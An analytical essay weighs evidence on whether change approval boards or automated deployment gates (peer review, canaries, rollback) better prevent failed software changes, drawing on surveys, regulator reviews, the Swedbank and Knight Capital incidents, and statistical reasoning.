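In the survey, the failure rate is 15% both with and without boards, so the correlation is zero. Yet boards prevent a quarter of the failures on payment systems. If a payment company that makes 1,000 changes a year concluded that boards have no effect and abolished its own, it would have 50 more failed changes a year.

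Here the riskiness of the system is a confounder, a third factor that influences both whether there is a board and how often changes fail. Confounding can also hide harm. Firms with boards might test more carefully, so that only 10% of their changes would fail without the board, but the delays and larger releases the board causes might raise that rate to 15%. If other firms also had a 15% failure rate, the survey would again show no difference, even though abolishing the boards would reduce failures.

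Researchers can adjust for a confounder by comparing like with like, as long as they asked about it. DeBellis says his team therefore tries to identify confounders before the survey, and gives organisation size as an example. Adjusting for size wouldn't help much here, because one bank can have both a payment system and a careers page. Even a question about risk wouldn't help with the table above, because every payment system in it has a board, so there are none without boards for comparison.

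Some overlap would make adjustment possible, though not easy. Suppose that 20 of the payment systems have no board and 20 of the websites have one, but the boards make no difference to the websites. The average failure rate is then 15% with a board and 16% without. Comparing payment systems only with each other shows the full gap of five points, but only 20 of them have no board. If the failure rates have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −2 to +12 points. Because the interval includes zero, a researcher might report "no significant difference" even though the boards work for payment systems.

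A claim of no effect therefore needs a confidence interval. With 500 respondents who have boards, 500 who don't, equal averages and the same spread of answers, the interval would be about 1.9 points either side of zero. That would exclude a large effect but still allow about four more or four fewer failures among the web shop's 200 deployments in a quarter. With 50 in each group, the interval would be about six points either side, and the survey couldn't rule out that boards cut failures from 15% to 9%. More respondents narrow the interval but don't remove confounding, so a million answers from the payment companies and websites in the table would give a very precise but still confounded estimate of zero.

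Errors in the answers make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that boards cut failures from 20% to 15% on otherwise identical systems, and that one respondent in five gets the question about boards wrong, perhaps because the board only gives advice. Each group then includes some respondents who belong in the other. Even if everyone reports failures accurately, the average failure rate is 16% in the group that reports having a board and 19% in the other, so the measured effect is three points instead of five.

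Since 2023 DORA has used a method that could support a claim that an effect is too small to matter. DeBellis calculates a range of plausible sizes for the effect and checks how much of it lies in a zone close to zero, which he calls the region of practical equivalence. If the whole range lies within the zone, the effect is probably negligible. If the range is wide and merely includes zero, the question remains open. DORA's findings on approval predate this method. In 2019 it reported finding *no evidence* of a link between approval and lower failure rates, which people often repeat as if DORA had shown that there is no link.

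### Why the finding on speed is sturdier

Most of these objections also apply to the finding that external approval slows delivery. It comes from the same respondents, who reported on both the board and the results, and systems with boards are probably riskier. Risky systems may need more testing, which slows them with or without a board, so the surveys probably overstate how much of the delay comes from approval.

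But the claim that boards cause some delay doesn't depend on surveys alone. If a board meets once a week and changes become ready at random times, a change waits three and a half days on average for the meeting. This wait follows from the schedule, so confounding can't explain it. A team could hide it by doing other work in the meantime or getting approval before writing the code, but the surveys suggest that most teams don't manage to, since respondents with external approval report longer lead times.

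Speed is also much easier to recall than failure rate. Someone who thinks that a change took four days when it took six will still choose "between one day and one week". Some teams report lead times under an hour and others over a month, so rough answers are enough to tell them apart. In 2017 the low performers' lead times were 440 times as long as the high performers', while their failure rate was five times as high. (Clustering makes the tiers as different as possible, so both multiples exaggerate the contrast between typical teams.) The differences in failure rate that matter to a board may be only a few percentage points, and a respondent's estimate could easily be off by that much.

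Theory helps less with failures too, because a weekly meeting can only add delay, while a board could push the failure rate either way.

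## What do records of real changes show?

Records of real changes show that financial firms deploy the vast majority of their changes without an incident, and that their boards reject few of the riskiest ones. The records don't show whether boards prevent failures, because rejected changes never go live and nobody learns whether they would have failed. Records avoid the guesswork in survey answers about failure rates, but they depend on someone identifying and recording which change caused an incident.

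### The FCA's review of 23 firms

In 2021 the FCA published a review of over a million changes that financial firms put into production in 2019. The FCA asked 23 firms (eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers) for 18 figures each, including how many changes of each type they had made and how many incidents had resulted. It asked four more firms for their full change and incident logs.

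Overall, 1.6% of changes caused an incident, and 14% of those incidents affected customers. For changes that firms classed as major, the rate was 3.8%, or 2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes. The totals are rough, since the FCA gives 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, which would be about 1.4% and 2% of a million changes. Still, a survey like DORA's would not show that major changes cause incidents more often, because 1.6% and 3.8% both fall in its lowest band.

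Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about how effective boards are as a check. An article on DZone, a website for software developers, quotes the passage to argue that traditional change management doesn't control risk. Kosli, a software vendor, cites the review alongside the claim in *Accelerate* that external approval is worse than no approval at all.

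The review also found that firms whose governance arrangements for changes were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, which fits the critics' case less well. Governance covers much more than a board, and the causation could run the other way, because a firm may well overhaul its arrangements after a run of bad incidents. Still, the finding doesn't support scrapping a change process to reduce failures.

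Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher change failure rate, though the FCA said the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The FCA also said that manual testing and peer review, which DORA recommends in place of a change approval board, are prone to human error.

The evidence supports the critics better on release size. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher change success rates than firms with longer release cycles. The FCA's success rate combines the number of incidents per change with how severe they were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed them. If firms file one ticket per release, some of the advantage may come from how changes are counted, as with the web shop's bundles of five. With only 23 firms, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and two or three unusual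 firms could create or hide any of these patterns.

### What a 90% approval rate can show

A board that approves almost everything looks useless, but it might not be. Suppose teams submit 1,000 major changes. The board rejects 100, and the teams deploy the other 900. At the FCA's rate of 3.8%, about 34 of the 900 fail. To judge the board, one would need a table of its decisions against the outcomes:

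| Board's decision | Would fail | Would not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 34 | 866 | 900 |
| Rejected | Unknown | Unknown | 100 |

The firm can fill in only the top row. Anywhere from 0 to 100 of the rejected changes might have failed, so without the board there would have been between 34 and 134 failures. The approval rate is 90% across that whole range. If none of the rejected changes was faulty, the board prevented no failures and blocked 100 good changes. If they were as risky as the rest, it prevented about 4 of 38 failures, the same as rejecting 100 changes at random. If 20 were faulty, it prevented 20 of 54, or 37%, and if all 100 were faulty, it prevented three quarters.

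A low approval rate would not show that a board exercises judgement either, since a board that tossed a coin for each change would reject about half of them.

The boards whose records show no rejections prevented no failures by rejecting changes. They may still have helped by moving a change to a quieter night, or by sending it back for more tests before passing it, if the firm recorded that as an approval.

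A board can also prevent failures before it meets, because people prepare for it. The web shop's developer might write the test plan for the new delivery threshold, try an order of exactly £40 and find the slip. Suppose 60 of 1,000 changes would fail if nobody expected a review, and preparing for one reduces that to 38. If the board then approves all 1,000, it has the worst possible record by the critics' standard, even though preparing for it prevented 22 failures.

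The FCA's review offers slight evidence of this. Firms did not consider "major" status much of a risk factor in project delivery, and the FCA suggested that major projects may get more sponsorship, resources and scrutiny. But the firms were giving opinions about whole projects, not counting failed changes.

Some of the preparation may also improve only the paperwork, not the change itself. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk questionnaire at the Royal Bank of Canada, where people who understand the scoring can shape their answers to make a change look safer. A firm might get some of the benefit of preparation without a board if its deployment software rejected any change without a test plan, though checking the quality of the plan automatically would be harder.

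### Why major changes fail more often

The 3.8% incident rate for major changes is weak evidence against boards. Major changes get the most scrutiny and are still more than twice as likely as other changes to cause an incident, but firms class a change as major because they consider it high-risk or high-impact. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the higher rate on the complexity of these changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts. Some larger firms gave changes required by regulators as an example, because these come with hard deadlines.

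Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for other changes. This gap doesn't show whether boards prevent incidents. If 6% of major changes would have caused an incident without a board, then boards prevented more than a third of those incidents, even though major changes were still nearly three times as risky as the rest. But the gap would be the same if boards had prevented nothing. The FCA's figures group changes only by type, so they can't be used to compare similar changes with and without board approval.

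Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, even though firms rush them through with fewer checks. This may not mean that checks make no difference, because the FCA offered two other explanations. Staff may already have an incident open for the problem they are fixing, so further trouble might not count as a new one. They may also be especially alert to risk during an emergency.

### Swedbank's outage

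The DZone article accepts that change management reduces the risk from undocumented changes. In April 2022, an undocumented change led to a serious outage at Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the decision by the Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes the case in detail.

On 28 April, staff changed a system that affects 49 important services, including online banking, so that the bank could comply with new EU sanctions rules. Someone set the system's parameters incorrectly. About 1.7 million deposits stopped, almost 960,000 customers saw the wrong balance, and around 160,000 of them couldn't make payments. The repair then delayed 2.1 million giro payments and made some customers' cash deposits appear twice, so they could spend money they didn't have. The bank considered all the errors fixed on 4 May.

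Staff had not followed the approval process. The change fell outside the bank's normal service window, so the rules required its Change Advisory Board to assess and approve it, which never happened. There was no formal change request, risk assessment or recovery plan. The bank also did not tell the supplier that had developed the system, even though the supplier had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change.

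The outage is therefore not evidence that Swedbank's board was bad at judging changes, and the board would probably have noticed two problems with this one. Its instructions were to consider whether a change's timing was suitable, including whether it fell near payday, and this change went in when most people in Sweden receive their pay and settle their bills. The lack of a recovery plan would also have been hard to overlook. The bank didn't have to report to the regulator under the new rules until 27 May, so it probably had time to choose a better night.

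The board would have been much less likely to prevent the wrong parameter, because people who approve a plan can't see a slip that someone makes while carrying it out. It might have made the outage smaller or shorter without preventing it. Swedbank's own view was that skipping the process probably slowed down its analysis of the incident and made the impact larger. (The bank was arguing at the time that its rules were adequate, so it had a reason to stress that staff had broken them.)

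Finansinspektionen fined Swedbank 850 million kronor because none of the bank's controls detected that the change was bypassing the process. It did not accept Swedbank's defence that its procedures were thorough, since a bank must also make sure that people follow them. It investigated only this incident and treated the breach as a single event, so the case doesn't show how often staff bypassed the board. After the outage, Swedbank began building a function into the system to ensure that changes follow the process. If that function blocks any change without an approved request, it is an automated gate that enforces human sign-off, and it would have stopped this change before anyone had to judge its merits.

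### Change tickets joined to incidents

A few organisations have linked their change tickets to their incident tickets, mostly to predict which changes will cause incidents. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) covers 91,000 changes at the Dutch bank ING in the second half of 2022. About 1% were linked to a high-priority incident. ING's software assigns each change a risk category using factors such as the number of services affected and the history of incidents. It had put 10.2% of the changes that caused incidents in the high-risk category, compared with 2.4% of the others.

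These percentages imply that about 100 of the roughly 1,000 changes that caused incidents were rated high-risk, as were about 2,200 changes that caused none. High-risk changes were roughly four times as likely as other changes to cause an incident. But about nine in ten of the changes that caused incidents were rated low or medium, so a board that reviewed only high-risk changes would not have seen them.

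*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 175,000 ING changes from the year to October 2023, of which 2.4% caused a high-priority incident. It tested the risk score that ING's approvers use when deciding whether a change is ready, and found an AUC of 0.55. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen change that caused an incident has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The two studies agree more closely than they seem to, because a warning that covers 10.2% of the bad changes and 2.4% of the good ones leaves most of the bad changes unmarked and has an AUC of only about 0.54.

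A score this weak would help explain why approvers let bad changes through. But the score may look weaker than it is, partly because approvers use it to prevent incidents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 high-scoring changes would cause incidents, and that approvers see the scores and require fixes for 76 of those 100. The other 24 cause incidents, so the incident rate for high-scoring changes is 2.4%, the same as for all changes, and the score looks worthless.

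Kapel and colleagues (2026) also trained three machine-learning models on past changes. The highest AUC among them was 0.71. The researchers preferred a different model for its "weighted recall" of 0.91, but that measure also counts harmless changes correctly left unflagged, so a model that never flagged anything would score about 0.98. The written description of the change was the most influential factor in their preferred model, which is mildly encouraging for boards because board members read that description.

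None of this measures what approval added, because ING cancels any change that doesn't get approval, so the bottom row of the table is missing there too. Which board handled a change slightly influenced the predictions, and less so once the researchers added the teams' track records. This influence probably reflects differences in the work each board oversees.

Arulpragasam and colleagues report that about four approvers look at each change at the Royal Bank of Canada, and that a review takes ten minutes on average. If each approver spends ten minutes, reviewing 100,000 changes a year takes about 67,000 hours, the full-time work of some forty people. The bank's questionnaire identified only about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. In a test on 203 changes, the researchers' model identified 22 of the 35 that caused major incidents (63%), with 18 false alarms.

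The model would look much less accurate in daily use, because bad changes made up a sixth of the test set but are extremely rare in practice. The researchers had about 183 changes that caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026, or roughly 33 a year. At the same error rates, the model would raise about 21 correct alarms and 10,700 false ones on 100,000 changes a year, so about one alarm in 500 would be right. A board that had to discuss every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously. Apart from any emergency changes, the 183 presumably got past the approvers. The researchers don't report how many other bad changes the approvers stopped or sent back for repair, and without that number one can't judge whether the forty people are worth their cost.

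The links between tickets are also unreliable. IBM studied 227,700 changes over seven months for a risk-prediction product it announced in 2021. Few incident records listed the change that had caused the incident, so IBM inferred the missing links statistically. It classed 2.1% of the changes as problematic, but that figure isn't comparable with ING's because it includes changes that staff had been unable to deploy at all.

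When Kapel and colleagues (2024) tried similar methods at ING, engineers who checked the proposed links between incidents and changes found more false links than the historical data had suggested. Guessing from the timing doesn't work either. In 153 cases with a known cause, the incident always came within an hour of the change that caused it, but the change closest in time was the cause in only 9.8% of them. Failure rates from ticket records are therefore likely to be too low. If teams with a formal process also record the links more carefully, the records will make boards look worse than they are.

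*Service Desk and Incident Impact Patterns Following ITIL Change Implementation* (Buhler, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2014) used an organisation's event logs to model how changes affect incidents. This, too, is a different question from what approval contributes.

A practitioner's article published by USENIX, a computer systems association, is one of the few direct accounts of what a review added. The writer's team had often had to stop all changes to its network and report on each proposed one in detail, so critical patches piled up and the network became less stable. The team then began approving changes at a daily meeting after well-informed technical discussion, but this did not significantly reduce the number of failures. This is one team's recollection, and other things may have changed at the same time. But the usual explanations for a board's poor results, that its members are too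 far from the work and meet too seldom, don't fit this case, because the reviewers were trusted experts who met every day.

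## What is the best case for keeping approval boards?

The best case for boards is that they do more than catch faulty changes, and change failure rate measures little of the rest. A defender can admit that boards reject few changes and still argue that they stop teams getting in each other's way, choose good times for changes, protect the business's interests, discourage carelessness and fraud, and record who accepted which risk.

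### What boards do besides catching faults

Boards can spot clashes between teams, as with the warehouse's new label-printing software. Advocates of peer review reply that a shared calendar shows the same schedule without making anyone wait. But a calendar only helps if people read it, and a meeting makes sure that somebody does. DORA would keep a board for coordination anyway.

The timing argument for boards is stronger than the change failure rate indicates, because the rate counts every failure equally. Suppose 12 of the web shop's deployments fail in a quarter, each for an hour, and that an hour's failure loses the shop 2,000 orders on a busy evening but 50 in the early morning. If four of the failures happen on busy evenings and the other eight in the early morning, the shop loses 8,400 orders. If a board moves every deployment to the early morning, the shop loses 600, though the change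 failure rate is still 6%.

Advocates of automated gates can fairly reply that a canary release limits the loss. If each fault affects only the 5% of visitors in the canary, the shop loses about 420 orders even with four failures on busy evenings. That depends on monitoring detecting the fault before everyone gets the new version. Software can also block deployments at busy times, but only if someone has specified those times.

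Boards can also ask whether a change is a good idea. Travis County's *Change Management Guide* requires staff in the Texas county to check that changes fit its business and technical plans. Wolters Kluwer (2024), which sells compliance software, lists inefficient prioritisation among the risks of a badly designed change process, alongside outages and security breaches. For example, someone from a shop's finance team might object to a delivery threshold that loses money. It seems better for finance to see the idea before anyone writes the code, since the shop has already paid for a finished change by the time it reaches the board. But someone would still need to ask whether the change is a good idea at that earlier stage.

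Defenders also expect people to behave better if they know that outsiders will look at their changes. A developer who wants to divert refunds might persuade a close colleague to approve the code, but would find it harder to recruit a stranger from another department. But an honest teammate who reads the code will see the account number in it, which a stranger who reads only the ticket will miss. A firm worried about fraud could get external approval without a board by having an outsider read the code for the few changes that move money.

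The last argument is accountability. After an outage, staff need to know what changed, and managers, auditors or regulators may want to know who agreed to it. A deployment tool records what changed better than a ticket does. It also records who approved the change, but a teammate who approves a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) is vouching for the code. Only someone with authority over the checkout can accept the risk of losing a day's sales. Critics doubt that boards provide real accountability either. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on *Accelerate*, says the book calls this "risk management theater", in which people tick boxes so they can later say they followed the process.

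The size of the change matters to all these arguments. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* points out that ITIL's meetings and paperwork were designed for large, infrequent changes. A firm that deploys fifty times a day can't discuss each deployment, but the same firm may move its payment system to a new supplier once in ten years, and a weekly meeting would hardly delay that.

### The IT Process Institute and unauthorised changes

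The main research in favour of change control comes from the non-profit IT Process Institute and from *The Visible Ops Handbook* by Kevin Behr, Gene Kim and George Spafford. Kim later co-wrote *Accelerate*, whose findings seem to conflict with that research.

The handbook grew out of visits to and discussions with organisations that already ran their systems well. Kim (2004) reports in a set of slides, *Auditable Security Controls Of Best In Class Security and IT Operations Organizations*, that these organisations had all independently arrived at the same way of working, which included a "culture of change management". The handbook recommends a board, which according to *Visible Ops*, a reader's notes on the book, should meet weekly and include people from operations, networking, security and the service desk, so that they can influence decisions together.

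The institute and researchers from three American universities then tested the idea by surveying 98 organisations about 63 controls from COBIT, a framework for governing IT, and 25 performance measures. Its *IT Controls Performance Study* reports that 21 "foundational" controls had the biggest impact. Organisations that used them had a 12–26% higher change success rate and 12–37% less unplanned work, meaning urgent repairs and other interruptions.

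Kim (2007), in *A Checklist for Process Improvement*, adds that high performers made five to 14 times more changes than the rest, often with more than 95% succeeding. This agrees with DORA's later finding that speed and stability can go together. According to Kim, the two controls that only high performers had were monitoring for unauthorised changes and defined consequences for people who made such changes on purpose.

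Neither of these controls requires a board. An administrator who logs in to a live server and edits a setting by hand bypasses peer review and automated tests as well as a board. Software that compares what is running with what somebody approved would catch the edit under either system. A team that uses peer review can therefore adopt both of Kim's controls, and its comparison will be more exact than a board's because it has the approved lines to compare with.

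Kim also writes that changes "must be reviewed and authorized" before they go live, but the two controls don't establish this. Lower performers may also have reviewed their changes, in which case the survey couldn't show whether approval helps.

A second survey, of 341 organisations, came closer to DORA's position. The IT Process Institute (2007) found that seven of twelve sets of common practices predicted top performance, and the other five had no statistically significant effect. Rigorous building, testing and rollback of releases had a broad effect. Tracking and overseeing changes were "necessary, but not sufficient on their own". The institute advised organisations to start with change management and work towards release management.

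*Accelerate* found that teams with no approval process did better than teams that needed outside approval for every change, which seems to conflict with the institute's claim that oversight is necessary. The institute may have meant oversight of any kind, including by colleagues, or it may have studied a different sort of organisation. Fortra's *Tripwire and Visible Ops*, a guide to the handbook's method, treats a change success rate of 70% as a sign that an organisation has completed the first phase. Where three changes in ten go wrong and people routinely edit live servers, almost any rule about who may change what could help. By contrast, DORA's respondents mostly came from organisations that were already interested in DevOps.

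Defenders of approval boards can point to the second survey, in which separation of duties, defined roles and reduced access to live systems together predicted higher performance. This supports involving a second person in changes and keeping developers from changing production alone, but it doesn't show that the second person should sit on a board.

These surveys share most of the weaknesses of DORA's, and the first was much smaller. Sixty-three controls and 25 measures make 1,575 possible pairs, so about 79 would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, unless the researchers corrected for this. The finding about monitoring may still be right, but Kim had a commercial interest in it. He was chief technology officer of Tripwire, which sold software that detects unauthorised changes and was one of four sponsors of the second survey. His 2004 slides had already matched Tripwire's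 product to the phases of the method.

Kim's figures on emergency changes also somewhat weaken the case for boards. He says that high performers class fewer than 5% of changes as emergencies, and that a rate above 10% is often a sign to auditors that people are using the label to avoid controls. Some firms in the FCA's review were close to 20%. A slow board gives staff a reason to call changes urgent, so making the ordinary route faster may work better than making it stricter.

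### Would anyone have stopped Knight Capital's loss?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a faulty deployment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings, and the SEC required it to pay a $12 million penalty.

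Knight had written new code for its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

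From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected that they were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

According to the SEC, a second reviewer could have prevented this, since a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have revealed the missed server. DORA recommends a somewhat different kind of peer review, which happens before the code goes live. The new code was working on seven servers, and nobody could have found by reading it that one server lacked a copy. A good reviewer might have objected to reusing the old flag, though that would have taken some knowledge of Power Peg's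 history.

Software would have checked the deployment better than a person, because it can compare the files on eight servers quickly and without relying on anyone's attention. It could also have limited the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't linked the limit to anything that would stop trading. The final positions totaled about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight had bought and those it owed. If they grew at an even rate, they passed the limit in about one second.

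The type of gate matters, however. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. An automatic rollback would have done the same thing faster. Knight needed a rule that stopped the router altogether. Before the market opened, one of its systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and no rule acted on them.

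A board would probably not have noticed the missed server, because the plan would have said that the code was going on all eight servers. Like the wrong parameter at Swedbank, the mistake came after a board would have made its decision. A board might have helped by asking how the team would confirm that the installation was complete, or what would happen if the team had to remove the new code. Boards ordinarily ask such questions, but the second would have helped only if somebody in the room remembered Power Peg.

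The case also shows that sign-off can be a weak check when the people signing are far from the work. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls with the business and technology units and concluded that the controls met the SEC's rule, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate about those controls, relying on a report in which eight senior employees made similar statements. These people were approving the control system as a whole, not individual changes, but advocates of peer review could fairly say that a board reading summaries has the same weakness.

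### What the rules require

Many organisations keep boards because they believe the law or their auditors require one. The three most relevant sets of rules all require approval or evidence of control, but none requires a weekly meeting.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, is the least specific and doesn't mention change boards. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting each year, and the auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion of those controls. Auditors look at software changes because an altered calculation could put a wrong figure in the accounts. They usually want to see that someone other than the developer approved each change and that the developer couldn't release it alone.

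Peer review recorded in a pipeline (the software that tests and deploys changes) can meet that standard if the pipeline is the only way into production. An auditor can then sample changes and check who wrote and approved each one. If administrators can still edit live servers directly, the record is much weaker evidence, and Kim's monitoring for unauthorised changes becomes useful. The IIA's *IT Change Management*, a guide from the professional body for internal auditors, says effective change management depends on preventive, detective and corrective controls. Peer review, monitoring and rollback could fill those three roles.

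The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is stricter. Version 4 requires documented approval by authorised parties for changes to the live systems it covers. When an organisation reviews its own code by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author who knows about secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. Management here can be anyone who has formal responsibility for releases and neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A change to the web shop's card payment page would therefore need a third person's approval as well as the teammate's review, but the third person could be the team's own lead, who could approve it in the pipeline within minutes.

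The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to ensure that all changes to their systems "are recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner" (Article 9, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Protection and prevention*). Management has to approve the change process, but the article doesn't require management or a board to approve each change. On this wording alone, peer review in a pipeline could comply.

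The technical standard that accompanies the law makes this less certain. Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires mechanisms to ensure that the functions that approve changes are independent of those that request and implement them, for the sake of objectivity and to prevent conflicts of interest. Whether a teammate qualifies as an independent approver depends on what "function" means. If it means a role in a particular change, a pipeline that stops authors from approving their own work might be enough. If it means a part of the organisation, the approver has to come from outside the team, because a teammate belongs to the same function as the author.

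The second reading seems safer for a bank, because the Commission writes of the need to "separate the functions". That reading would rule out DORA's recommended arrangement for such firms, but it wouldn't require a board. An independent approver could read the code and the test results in the pipeline and approve the change the same day. In an emergency, firms may approve a change after making it if they have adequate safeguards. The article also covers changes to security parameters, which would probably include widening an AI agent's permissions on a bank's live systems.

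AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, objected to this kind of detail, saying the draft standard went beyond current practice and curtailed firms' discretion over change management. Supervisors seem most concerned about large changes. In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act*, written for Malta's financial regulator, Aquilina (2026) encourages firms to have their management body explicitly approve the scope, budget and risk tolerance of material changes, such as moving to the cloud or replacing a core platform. He also wants approvers of these changes to be separate from implementers. A senior committee is well placed to make these decisions, which a teammate reviewing code has no authority to make.

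## How well do automated gates catch bad changes?

Automated gates catch most faults that quickly cause crashes or errors, as long as the change goes through the gate. They are much worse at catching faults that are rare or slow to appear. Operators publish more about false alarms than about misses, probably because a false alarm is easy to recognise afterwards, while nobody may ever trace a missed fault to the change that caused it.

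### What each gate can see

Tests before merging run the new code on inputs that somebody chose. The web shop's tests would catch the slip at exactly £40, but only because someone thought to test an order of that amount. Test machines also differ from live ones. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to stop bad deployments on Azure, its cloud service. The faults it caught most often included updates that had passed tests on the latest hardware and software, then failed on older versions in production.

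Configuration checks compare a settings or data file with a description of a valid file. Such a check could reject a delivery threshold of "forty", but it would accept £4 unless someone had set a minimum. If the description is wrong, the check will approve bad files.

A canary release exposes the change to real customers. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the health checks that every code and configuration change at Meta has to pass. Each check has a measurement (such as the share of requests that fail), a limit, and a rule about which stages of the release it applies to. The limit can be fixed, such as 1%, or relative to machines still running the old version. A relative limit is less affected by ordinary fluctuations, because a busy evening raises errors on both sets of machines. But a canary can only detect what it measures. It would probably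 miss the slip at exactly £40, since charging for delivery doesn't produce an error and few orders come to exactly £40.

A waiting period helps catch slow faults. A program with a memory leak keeps taking memory without releasing it, so it can run normally for hours before it fails. In one Azure release, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after the update, so the web shop's half-hour canary would have missed the fault. Memory leaks also make the statistics harder. Many methods for comparing two versions assume that the new one raises the error rate by a constant factor over time, and *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) points out that memory leaks break this assumption.

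Waiting to observe one change holds up the changes queued behind it, as a weekly board meeting does. Azure dealt with this by running two analyses. A quick one covers the hour before and after each deployment and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days of data, takes about three hours to run, and can still stop a rollout already under way.

Automatic rollback limits how long a fault does harm, but only after another gate has detected it. It can't recover parcels the shop has already sent out at a loss, and at Knight Capital, removing the new code spread the fault.

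### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose a canary receives 10,000 requests, and 0.1% of requests fail under the old version. The canary would have 10 errors on average even if the new version added none, but the actual number varies by chance. If errors occur independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* errors when the average is *m* is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!.

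Suppose the canary stops a release at 17 or more errors. It would stop a harmless change about 3% of the time. A change that doubles the error rate produces 20 errors on average, and the canary would stop it about 78% of the time. Lowering the limit would catch more of these changes but would also stop more harmless ones.

More traffic improves both figures. The table keeps false alarms at 2–3% and varies the size of the canary:

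| Requests to the canary | Average errors, old version | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubled error rate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 17 | 3% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 120 | 3% | Almost 100% |

If the web shop's canary gets 5% of requests, the whole site needs 400,000 requests an hour for the canary to receive 10,000 in half an hour. A shop with a tenth of that traffic would have to wait five hours for the same protection. Meta's engineers can skip some checks on the smallest canaries because the samples are too small to support a conclusion.

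Rare faults are much harder to detect. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 requests, a canary that serves 10,000 requests will produce an average of 0.1 such errors, and the probability of none is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. Even if one occurs, it will be hard to notice among the ten ordinary errors. After the full release, the larger shop would have about four of these errors an hour. That hardly matters if the error is a page that fails to load, but it matters a lot if the error charges a customer twice.

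Adding more measurements can catch more kinds of fault, but it also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent measurements, each with a 2.7% false alarm rate, about 24% of harmless changes would set off at least one alarm. Checking the same measurement every minute also increases false alarms, unless the operator uses a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

Many alarms will be false even with a single measurement. Suppose 12 of the shop's 200 changes in a quarter are faulty and each doubles the error rate. The canary would catch about nine of them and also stop about five of the 188 good changes, so roughly one alarm in three would be false.

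### What operators have measured

Microsoft published the most complete figures. When a fault appears on Azure, Microsoft's Gandalf system compares the fault's timing and location with every rollout in progress, estimates which rollout caused it, and decides whether the damage justifies stopping that rollout. Li and colleagues report Gandalf's 2018 results as precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of bad changes it caught).

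For the services that manage customers' virtual machines, Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Its precision was 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. Li and colleagues give recall as 99.8%, but by the usual definition it would also be 37 out of 39, because Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 real faults. The 99.8% is roughly the share of all deployments that Gandalf didn't wrongly approve. A recall of 94.9% is still impressive, but with only 39 faults, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 99%.

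One miss happened because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. Both faults showed up somewhere, but not in a form the software could use.

Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early, with 92.4% precision, in software on the machines that host customers' virtual machines. Li and colleagues claim 100% recall for this software because no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, but that standard leaves out any missed faults with smaller effects.

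In one case, Gandalf also correctly stopped a rollout that the experts thought was safe. The team insisted from past experience that the update had not caused the failures, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. When Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage, the team investigated further and found that the update was at fault. A gate's real catch rate therefore also depends on the people who can overrule it.

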